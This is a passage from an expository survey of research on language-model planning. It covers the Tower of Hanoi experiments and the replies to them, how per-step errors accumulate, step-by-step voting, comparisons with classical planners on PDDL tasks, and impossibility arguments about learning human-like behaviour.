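3. Use the same method to move the other n − 1 disks from the second peg to the third.

If T(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1. Since T(1) = 1, this gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. No solution is shorter, because the largest disk can move only when all the others are together on another peg. Getting them there takes at least T(n − 1) moves, and so does moving them back on top of the largest disk. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

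The player doesn't need to keep track of the recursion. On odd-numbered moves, the player moves the smallest disk. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The smallest disk always goes round the pegs in the same direction, from first to second to third if n is even and from first to third to second if n is odd. For three disks, this gives the following solution.

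| Move | Disk | From peg | To peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | Medium | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Small | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | Large | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | Small | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | Medium | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | Small | 1 | 3 |

A program that knows the current position and the previous move can therefore find the next move in constant time. It can also work out which disk moves at a distant step, without going through the earlier ones, by writing the step number in binary, counting the zeros at the end and adding one. Step 4 is 100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. A program that knows the rule needs no search, and its only difficulty is the number of moves.

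### Apple's experiment

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested language models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. They chose puzzles that they could enlarge step by step without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
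| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Grows roughly in proportion to n |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack | Grows roughly in proportion to n |

The researchers mainly compared models with and without extended reasoning, using two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Newer models have since replaced all four. Each model tested could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the researchers analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Solutions didn't have to be the shortest.

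On small puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. R1 succeeded in 18.2 per cent of its attempts with eight disks and almost none with nine.

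The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although most had plenty of tokens left. The researchers interpreted this decline, which was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini, as a fundamental limit on how well reasoning scales. When the prompt included the recursive algorithm, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size.

The number of moves a puzzle required poorly predicted whether a model would fail it. Models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take about 100 moves, yet consistently failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare in the training data.

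### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

Lawsen (2025) replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote largely with Claude Opus. He argued that the collapse came from the design of the experiment. His first objection was that the answers were too long. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution takes 82,000, so only the 12-disk solution fits within the 64,000-token limit.

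The models failed well before that point, at around eight disks. An early version of Lawsen's comment put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that models repeat the full list of moves at every step. He corrected this after readers pointed out that the models don't do that. He then argued that the models were choosing to stop early. One model had written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

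Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that the first wrong move usually came long before the end. It typically came within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 moves with ten disks, and after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves with eight. Setting R1 to always choose its most likely next token, which removes random variation, didn't prevent the collapse.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output-limit explanation more directly. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. Its success rate still dropped sharply at around eight disks, so a limit on the length of one answer can't be the full explanation. When two copies of the model took turns and discussed the puzzle, they began to struggle at four disks. The two copies mostly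 made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

Models differ greatly in how often they give up early. *Lost in Context* (2026) tested six models on puzzles with up to 12 disks and separated failures where the model gave up despite having room to continue from those where it could not solve the puzzle. Giving up accounted for 73 per cent of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66 per cent for R1, but only 11 per cent for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures support Lawsen's explanation for the two main reasoning models in Apple's experiment, but not for models in general. They also do not fit easily with the early wrong moves that Apple found, although Apple analysed only answers in the requested format, which may have excluded some where a model gave up.

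*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of test to nine puzzles and to newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It again reports a sharp collapse in performance on the Tower of Hanoi once the solution is too long for a model to keep track of the disks. Stronger models are now available, so the results don't show how many disks current models can handle.

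Lawsen's second objection was clearly correct. Apple's River Crossing test included cases with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution. Apple removed these cases from the revised paper but pointed out that the models already failed with three pairs, which can be solved.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river-crossing puzzles. It reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The larger puzzle is easy because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this takes everyone over in 197 crossings. Like the Tower of Hanoi, it has a long solution with a simple pattern. The smaller puzzles have few valid solutions and no such pattern.

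Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy but acknowledges that he ran too few trials for a firm conclusion. The answers took under 5,000 tokens, whereas a full list of the moves would have taken about 330,000. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data and that they wanted to test whether models could carry out the steps themselves. A model that can state the method in a program may still be unable to follow it for all 32,767 moves.

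### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. The probability that it gets t moves right in a row is pᵗ. With 99.9 per cent accuracy per move, it solves a ten-disk puzzle about 36 per cent of the time. With 99 per cent accuracy, it succeeds about 0.003 per cent of the time. For an even chance of solving a 20-disk puzzle, its error rate must be below about 7 × 10⁻⁷, or one mistake in 1.5 million moves.

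Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find the number of steps H that a model completes with probability s:

H = ln s ÷ ln p.

A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9 per cent this rises to 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps can thus let a model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Researchers have applied the same reasoning to agents working on longer and more varied tasks. If an agent's error rate were constant, it would have a kind of half-life, the task length at which its chance of success falls to half.

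The formula makes strong assumptions. In Apple's version of the Tower of Hanoi, a legal move in the wrong direction isn't fatal because the model can undo it. Error rates can also change with the size of the puzzle. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first mistake often came around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1 per cent per move. At that rate, it would solve only 73 per cent of five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, but its actual results on them were nearly perfect. With 12 disks, it sometimes failed before move 50.

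Random errors may still explain much of the collapse. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks' labels shuffled so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy fell as c increased, and the decline matched a formula for how small random errors accumulate. The paper concludes that the models' reasoning hadn't failed, although a good fit doesn't rule out other causes.

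Sinha and colleagues removed planning from the task. They gave the models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But without written reasoning, even the best of the open models in this test, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake by the end of turn 15.

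The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers a model's history contained, the more mistakes it made at turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories full of errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected by earlier mistakes, possibly because they didn't refer back to their earlier totals.

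In a final test, the researchers gave the models many words at once and measured how many they could add with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. Among the models that could reason first, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. It might still fail to write out an 11-disk solution, which takes 2,047 moves, because each Tower of Hanoi move depends on the current position, whereas numbers can be added in any order or in groups.

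### Voting on every move

An agent can also reduce errors by checking each step before taking the next. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this approach to solve the 20-disk puzzle in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1-mini, a relatively small model without extended reasoning.

MAKER sends the model a separate request for each move. The request contains the current position, the previous move and a strategy that works for any even number of disks, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the request until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then uses that answer to build the next request.

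Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. For any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror image in which every vote is reversed and the wrong answer wins. The winner has exactly k more votes than the loser in both, so the first sequence is (p ÷ (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. The right answer therefore wins with probability

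pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If each vote is 99.9 per cent accurate, a small increase in the required lead makes an enormous difference over 20 disks.

| Required lead, k | Chance that a move is wrong | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | About 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The vote lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, s, so the total number of requests grows in proportion to s × log s. Voting on complete solutions wouldn't work nearly as well, because almost every long solution would contain a mistake and hardly any two would match.

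Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes and discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more likely to be wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for shorter ones. In a preliminary test, they ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. But errors weren't completely independent in the full run, where one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

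Voting increases errors if the model is usually wrong about a particular step. If only 40 per cent of votes are right and all the others agree, voting until one answer leads by three selects the wrong answer 77 per cent of the time. The Tower of Hanoi avoids this problem because every move follows from the same simple rule. Separate requests also mean that the model never has to read a long history. Its error rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew, which suggests that accumulated text, more than the size of the puzzle, causes the errors in long answers.

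The researchers, not the model, divided the task into steps and supplied the strategy. Their result shows that an unreliable model can reliably carry out a very long plan, but not that it can find the plan. They regard finding a suitable division into steps as an open problem, and their early experiments on it used multiplication of long numbers. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can also solve the Tower of Hanoi.

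A model can learn the recursive method itself if the training examples break it into small enough pieces. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch and ran it in a loop with an external memory. It read one instruction at a time, such as "move three disks from peg 1 to peg 3", and either made a move or replaced the instruction with smaller ones. In one version, the model had to calculate where in memory to find its next instruction, and it solved 92 per cent of puzzles with 1 to 15 disks. Most of its failures came from arithmetic with numbers it hadn't seen in training. A version that always took its next instruction from the top of a stack didn't need this arithmetic and solved puzzles with up to 20 disks. Here too, people had chosen the algorithm and the form of each step.

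### Short solutions that need search

Language models can also fail on puzzles with short solutions and small state spaces. The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one empty space on a three-by-three board, and the player slides tiles into the space until they are in order. Half of the 9! = 362,880 arrangements, or 181,440, are solvable, each in at most 31 moves. A program can search them all in well under a second or store the best move for each one in a table.

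In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four models 50 random 8-puzzles to solve without code or other tools. Any valid solution counted. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30 per cent when the prompt included examples of a systematic search and 22 per cent when the examples showed ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle in all its attempts and Llama 3.1 8B solved none. Both usually failed by making an illegal move.

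The researchers then removed the need to work out which moves were legal. At each turn, they gave the model the current board, a list of all legal moves and its previous move. The model chose one move, and a program updated the board. Each model had up to 50 moves per puzzle, but none solved a single puzzle. The models went in loops or chose moves that brought the board no closer to the goal.

The NP-hardness of the sliding-tile puzzle on n-by-n boards can't explain these failures, because the board is always three by three. Occasional errors can't explain them either, because a model with a 1 per cent error rate per move would still complete a 31-move solution 73 per cent of the time. In MAKER, the model only had to apply a rule, given in the prompt, that determined every move. In the 8-puzzle, the models had to find a useful move themselves, and a list of legal moves doesn't show which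 one leads towards the goal. Schepanowski and Ling note that language models can often solve such puzzles by writing or calling basic search code.

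## Language models against classical planners

In 2022 and 2023, researchers found that language models usually failed at small planning tasks, and many concluded that such models could not plan. By 2026, the best models, working without tools, solved about as many tasks as leading planning programs, and these tasks were far larger than the earlier ones. A task's complexity class is a poor predictor of whether a model or a planner will do better on it.

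### Early failures on small tasks

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on domains from planning competitions. A domain, such as Blocksworld, is a family of tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions. The main test had 600 Blocksworld tasks with at most five blocks. The model read the rules in English and one solved example, then wrote a plan for a new task, and a program checked the plan. Picking up a block and putting it down were separate actions, so moving a block took two actions.

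In a later version of the paper, GPT-4 solved 34.3 per cent of the tasks and InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8 per cent. Five blocks have only 501 arrangements, so computational complexity can't explain these failures. Finding an optimal plan is harder in theory than finding any plan, but GPT-4 did almost as well at it (33 per cent). In another test, the solved example had the same start and goal as the new task, with the goal facts in a different order. GPT-4 could have copied the example's plan, but it failed 23 per cent of the time.

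A companion study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), compared the tasks that GPT-4 solved with those it failed, and concluded that the usual measures of planning difficulty do not apply to language models. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) reported that an average of only about 12 per cent of GPT-4's plans worked across several domains. It suggested that models retrieve approximate plans from their training instead of working them out. It also stated that the choice of model makes little difference, but its Blocksworld scores ranged from 11 per cent for Gemini Pro to 48 per cent for Claude 3 Opus.

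### A comparison on larger tasks

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) compared language models with classical planners on 360 tasks, 45 in each of eight domains. They took the domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition but generated new tasks to reduce the risk that models had seen them in training. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps. A 2026 version of the paper added Gemini 3.1 Pro.

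Each model received the task in PDDL, the standard language for describing planning tasks, with two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. Any valid plan counted, and a program called VAL checked every step. The planners had 30 minutes per task on one processor core, with 8 GiB of memory.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition, solved 234 and 227. GPT-5 solved 205, and LAMA, an older planner that researchers often use for comparison, solved 204. Of the earlier OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. To have an even chance of writing a valid plan that long, a model with a constant error rate would have to average less than one mistake in about 2,500 steps.

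A lead of 11 tasks, with one attempt at each, is too small to show that Gemini is the better planner in general. The three planners also had different strengths, and using the best one for each domain would have solved 253 tasks.

The models also used far more computing power. The planners typically solve a task within seconds, while the models need large clusters of graphics processors. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of processor memory. Corrêa and his co-authors estimate that the models use several orders of magnitude more energy than the planners.

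### Does the complexity class predict the winner?

Malte Helmert analysed the complexity of many competition domains one by one. Helmert (2001) points out that finding some plan can be easy in a domain where finding an optimal plan is infeasible. The comparison by Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and in most of its domains a simple rule finds one:

- In Miconic, an elevator can take passengers to their floors one at a time.
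- In Transport, a vehicle can deliver packages one at a time.
- In Rovers, planetary rovers can collect and send back their data one item at a time.
- In Childsnack, a kitchen can save the gluten-free ingredients for the children who need them.
- In Floortile, robots can paint the farthest row of a rectangular floor first and then back away.
- In Spanner, an agent walks along a one-way path to a gate with loose nuts. Each spanner works only once, so the agent should pick up every spanner it passes.

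Unlike Blocksworld, Sokoban has no simple rule for solving it. An agent pushes boxes to marked squares and cannot pull them, so one bad push can make the task unsolvable. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete.

The table shows the number of tasks solved out of 45. The last column gives Gemini's score after the researchers replaced all the names with random strings.

| Domain | Finding any plan | Longest plan LAMA found | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, scrambled names |
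|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | P | 21 steps | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Floortile | P on rectangular floors | 62 | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Transport | P | 212 | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack | P | 252 | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Sokoban | PSPACE-complete | 860 | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | P | 1,194 | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Rovers | P | 1,194 | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Miconic | P | 1,438 | 45 | 36 | 35 |

A domain's complexity class doesn't predict whether Scorpion Maidu or Gemini wins in these domains. Scorpion Maidu won by 22 to 15 in Sokoban, which is PSPACE-complete, but it also won in two domains that are easy in theory, Miconic (45 to 36) and Rovers (31 to 16). Gemini won by 45 to 30 in Spanner, which is just as easy. A single PSPACE-complete domain is too little evidence to tell whether models generally do worse when a task requires real search.

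Plan length fits the results somewhat better, probably because a model has to write every step correctly. Gemini lost in three of the four domains with the longest plans and won in three of the four with the shortest. The measure is rough, since it includes only tasks that LAMA solved.

Spanner is an easy domain, but it can be hard for planners because of how they estimate distance to the goal. Hoffmann (2005), in *Where “Ignoring Delete Lists” Works*, credits the rapid progress of planners between 1998 and 2004 mainly to estimates that ignore deletions. In Spanner, tightening a nut deletes the fact that the spanner is usable. If the planner ignores this deletion, one spanner seems enough for every nut, so the estimate doesn't favour picking up more. The planner may find that it has too few only at the gate, when it can't go back. With 20 nuts and 20 spanners, only one of about a million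 possible selections works. LAMA, which relies on such estimates, solved only 15 Spanner tasks.

A model can avoid this search if it uses the right rule. In Blocksworld, Gemini's written reasoning often followed the simple method of unstacking every block first. The planners in the comparison were general-purpose programs without such rules. The domains came from the competition's Learning Track, where planners first train on about 99 easy tasks from each domain (Seipp and Segovia-Aguas, 2023, *IPC 2023*). A planner trained this way might have been a closer match for a model that had already read about Blocksworld.

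### Scrambled names

Meaningful names can help a language model, since an action called "drive" suggests that a truck ends up somewhere else. Corrêa and colleagues therefore made a second version of every task in which random strings replaced the names of all actions, objects and facts. The states and plans stayed the same, so neither the task's complexity nor a classical planner's score changed. Any change in a language model's score came from how it processes the task description.

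GPT-5 fell from 205 solved tasks to 152, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1 from 20 to none. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 to 231, three fewer than Scorpion Maidu solved. Gemini wrote much more before answering and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

In its reasoning, Gemini consistently identified the disguised versions of Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never those of Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. With the domains disguised, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group of four. If its success depended on recognising a domain, its score should have fallen less in the four it identified. Recognition therefore doesn't explain most of its success, although it may still have learned useful methods from similar tasks in training.

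### How close model plans are to optimal

Even weaker models often find a shortest plan when they succeed on small tasks. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four older models on 40 solvable tasks. GPT-4o did best, solving 31 when it reasoned step by step. Of all successful plans, 83 per cent had the optimal length. Most failures came from actions whose preconditions did not hold.

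Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on much larger Blocksworld tasks. In the standard version, each task names a few target blocks, each in a different tower, and the goal is to stack them in a given order. The lowest target already stands on the table. The researchers could therefore calculate the length of the shortest plan without searching:

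2 × (blocks on top of targets) + 2 × (targets − 1).

In the smallest task of one set, seven blocks lie on one target and three on the other. Moving these ten blocks to the table takes 20 actions and stacking one target on the other takes two, so the shortest plan has 22 actions.

| Set | What grows | Tasks | Gemini: valid (optimal) | LAMA: valid (optimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge | Towers, their height and the number of targets | 33 | 16 (16) | 7 (6) |
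| Harvest | Number of towers, with one target in each | 43 | 14 (9) | 5 (2) |
| High Towers | Height, with a single target | 48 | 13 (13) | 2 (2) |
| Interleaved Harvest | Number of towers, with two targets in each | 50 | 18 (5) | 10 (5) |

Gemini found valid plans for only 61 of the 174 tasks, and 43 of those plans were optimal, although the paper describes it as keeping to the optimal length with near-perfect precision. The detailed results give success rates of 33 and 36 per cent for the two Harvest sets, but the main text gives about 58 per cent for both. LAMA's Interleaved plans for eight and ten towers were optimal and Gemini's were 26 actions longer, yet the paper describes LAMA's Interleaved plans as consistently longer than Gemini's.

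LAMA had only 60 seconds per task. In the competition tasks it had 30 minutes, and it solved 28 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks. An optimal planner with the same 60-second limit solved one of the 174 tasks. The time limit may therefore explain part of Gemini's advantage.

The first three sets also leave out the NP-hard part of optimal Blocksworld planning, because no target lies on another, so there are no deadlocks. Gemini's longest valid plan in these sets had 766 steps and was optimal, which shows that it can clear targets and then stack them, a simple rule, over hundreds of steps. It used about 47 reasoning tokens per step, as expected of a model following a fixed procedure. In the Interleaved set, where targets share towers and the order of moves matters more, most of Gemini's valid plans were longer than necessary, typically by 25 to 35 per cent.

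### Two planning abilities

A single score can hide the difference between following a plan and finding one. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models on 1,040 questions, 130 for each of eight kinds of task. Some questions were about a single step, such as which actions are possible now or what an action changes. Others were about everything that could follow, such as whether a fact can ever become true, or which facts must become true at some point in every plan. The models answered directly, after written reasoning, or as agents that kept notes in files.

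The researchers then used a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question. The simplest version has one ability, θ, and one difficulty, b, and gives the probability of a correct answer as σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The version that best balanced accuracy and simplicity had two abilities and multiplied their probabilities:

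σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Suppose a model's ability is two points above a question's difficulty on one scale and two points below it on the other. The probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, which multiply to give about a 10 per cent chance of a correct answer. If strength in one ability could make up for weakness in the other, the chance would be 50 per cent.

Huang and colleagues distinguish operational reasoning, which concerns single steps, from structural enumeration, which concerns what is reachable. Larger models and models that reasoned in writing were better at operational reasoning but hardly better at structural enumeration. This difference resembles one in complexity theory. Applying one action is easy for a program, but deciding whether a fact can ever become true is, like plan existence, PSPACE-complete in general. The resemblance doesn't prove that complexity caused the failures on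 these questions.

In another experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete and correct list of the reachable facts. Its accuracy on questions about reachable facts rose from 57 to 70 per cent. A false list lowered accuracy by about 23 percentage points compared with no list, so the content of the list mattered. When the model had to produce the list itself by writing a program, accuracy was only 35 per cent. None of the models had more than 27 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether much larger models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same weakness.

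### Models that write the problem for a planner

A language model can act as a formaliser, translating a description in ordinary language into PDDL, and leave the search for a plan to a classical planner. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, add what they call a higher-order formaliser, a model that writes a short program that prints the PDDL.

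The amount a model has to write depends on the arrangement. The table compares Blocksworld with the Tower of Hanoi, assuming the starting position follows a simple pattern.

| What the model writes | What does the search | Blocksworld, n blocks | Tower of Hanoi, n disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | The model | Up to about 4n actions | At least 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| The formal problem | A planner | Up to about 3n facts | About n²/2 facts for large n |
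| A program that prints the formal problem | A planner | Almost constant | Almost constant |

The usual formal description of the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi has fewer than 300 facts, while the plan has 1,048,575 moves, all of which the planner still has to find and write. In Blocksworld, the plan and the formal description grow at similar rates, so formalising helps mainly because the model can translate one fact at a time without working out what to do. If the blocks start in an irregular arrangement, the program has to list their positions and is no longer short.

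Jiang and colleagues tested three models on Blocksworld tasks with 5 to 100 blocks. When the models wrote plans directly, their accuracy fell to 20 per cent or less at 30 blocks. When used to translate the tasks into a formal language instead, Gemini 3 Flash was still perfect at 100 blocks, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fell to 30 per cent. Translating one sentence at a time raised Qwen's accuracy to 100 per cent. The poor results for direct planning are hard to reconcile with Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on tasks with up to 477 blocks, although that model was stronger and received the tasks in PDDL.

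The researchers then wrote 270 tasks whose short descriptions stand for long lists of facts. One sentence might state that all the even-numbered blocks out of 10,000 are in one stack. Jiang and colleagues report that their best models had perfect accuracy on these tasks when they wrote programs. On larger tasks in two domains, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used between 1.5 and nearly four times as many reasoning tokens when it wrote the facts itself than when it wrote a program. In an extra test in the Childsnack domain, with 300 children, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the facts correctly 80 per cent of the time and DeepSeek 90 per cent, but neither could complete a task with 1,000 children.

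These scores measure translation more than planning. The planner often failed on the large tasks, so a formal problem counted as a success if it exactly matched the correct one, even if the planner could not solve it.

If the translation is wrong, the planner may return a valid plan for a different task. Huang and colleagues found that most failures of Qwen's programs came from errors in describing the task or listing its states. The programs listed the states correctly for 325 of the 1,040 questions, and the final answer was correct for all 325.

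### Models that write a search heuristic

A model can also give a planner advice about a domain in the form of code. The researchers behind the competition comparison described this method in an earlier paper, *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025):

1. The model reads a description of the domain and writes several Python functions, each of which estimates how far a state is from the goal.
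2. A planner tries each function on a set of training tasks.
3. The planner keeps the function that works best and uses it to search for plans in new tasks.

In Spanner, for example, a useful function could compare the number of loose nuts with the number of usable spanners the agent is carrying or can still reach. If there are too few spanners, the planner can abandon that state at once instead of continuing to the gate. The usual estimate misses the shortage because it ignores that spanners wear out.

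A bad function can slow the search or cause the planner to miss a solution, but it can't make the planner accept an invalid plan, because the planner still checks the preconditions of every action. The model also has to write the function only once for each domain, so solving more tasks in that domain requires no further calls to the model.

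## Claims that agent behaviour cannot be learned or certified

The description of a planning task states exactly what each action does and what counts as success, so a planner can check any plan against it. Nobody has a comparable description of how people behave, or of everything an agent might do to pursue a goal. Two papers nevertheless present impossibility proofs about behaviour in general. One concludes that no practical method can learn human-like behaviour from examples, and the other that no algorithm can certify that an agent will always keep its goal. Each proof covers a much wider class of cases than the people or agents its conclusion is about.

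### The Ingenia theorem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who tries to build a human-like AI by training it on examples of human behaviour. They make the task easier than it would be in reality. The examples contain no errors, a suitable program is sure to exist, and the engineer can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

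They call the engineer's problem AI-by-Learning. Its input is a size limit K and a sampler, which returns a random pair (s, b) each time the engineer calls it. Here s is a situation, written as n bits, and b is something a person might do in that situation. The task is to find a program A, no longer than K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains the human-like ones for situation s. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 are human-like, a random guess is right 1 per cent of the time, and the learned program A has to do better than that by at least ε(n). The learning method can fail most of the time, as long as it finds such a program with probability at least δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be very small, but for large n they must be at least 1/nᵈ for some constant d. For example, with d = 2 and n = 1,000, each needs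 to be at least one in a million.

The theorem states that AI-by-Learning is intractable. It holds even if every candidate program runs in polynomial time, so the difficulty is in finding the program rather than running it. Kalai similarly suggested that an efficient program for conversation might exist but take exponential resources to find.

### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A sampler returns pairs (x, y), where x has n bits and y is a single bit. There is a size limit k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

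- Perfect: some efficient program no longer than k always predicts y from x.
- Chance: no program of that length predicts y with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(nᶜ), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the margin above one half is about 10⁻³⁰. The two cases are very different, but there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits, far too many to try each one. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard.

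Suppose a fast learning method M could solve AI-by-Learning. It would also give a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Run M on the pairs (x, y) with K = k, treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour. A random guess is now right half the time.
2. Test the program that M returns on new pairs and count its correct predictions.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
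4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

In the perfect case, there is a program to find. If M finds a good one only once in 100 runs, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is less than 0.005 per cent. If good programs are right 51 per cent of the time, a million new pairs are enough to distinguish them from guesses. In the chance case, no program within the size limit can pass the test. M therefore cannot exist unless NP-complete problems have fast randomised algorithms. Few specialists believe such algorithms exist, but nobody has ruled them out.

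The proof depends on the size limit. The chance case rules out only programs of length k or less, so a method that could return a longer program might beat chance in both cases, and its success would not show which case holds. An engineer who can use a network much larger than necessary has an easier problem than the one in the proof.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any AI built within the next few decades or so can only be a "decoy" that resembles human cognition, and that systems seem human-like only because the tests are too weak. They also argue that engineers couldn't avoid the problem by modelling perception, language and other abilities separately, because they would have no tractable way to put the parts together.

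### Human data and arbitrary data

The reduction needs a learning method that works on any pairs Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, even if they have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a method could learn human behaviour and still fail on those pairs. The theorem doesn't rule out such a method. The main text of van Rooij and colleagues' paper describes the data as human behaviour, but the appendix assumes a method that learns "regardless of the distribution".

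Guerzhoy shows that the same argument would also rule out learning tasks that programs can learn. If we replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the mathematics stays the same and seems to prove that no practical method can learn to label the photographs. A neural network learned to do so in 2012. A defender could object that ImageNet has a fixed size, while the theorem concerns what happens as inputs grow. Guerzhoy's other example, deciding whether an image's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, avoids this objection because the images can be any size. A program can easily learn this rule, yet the argument would imply that learning it is intractable too.

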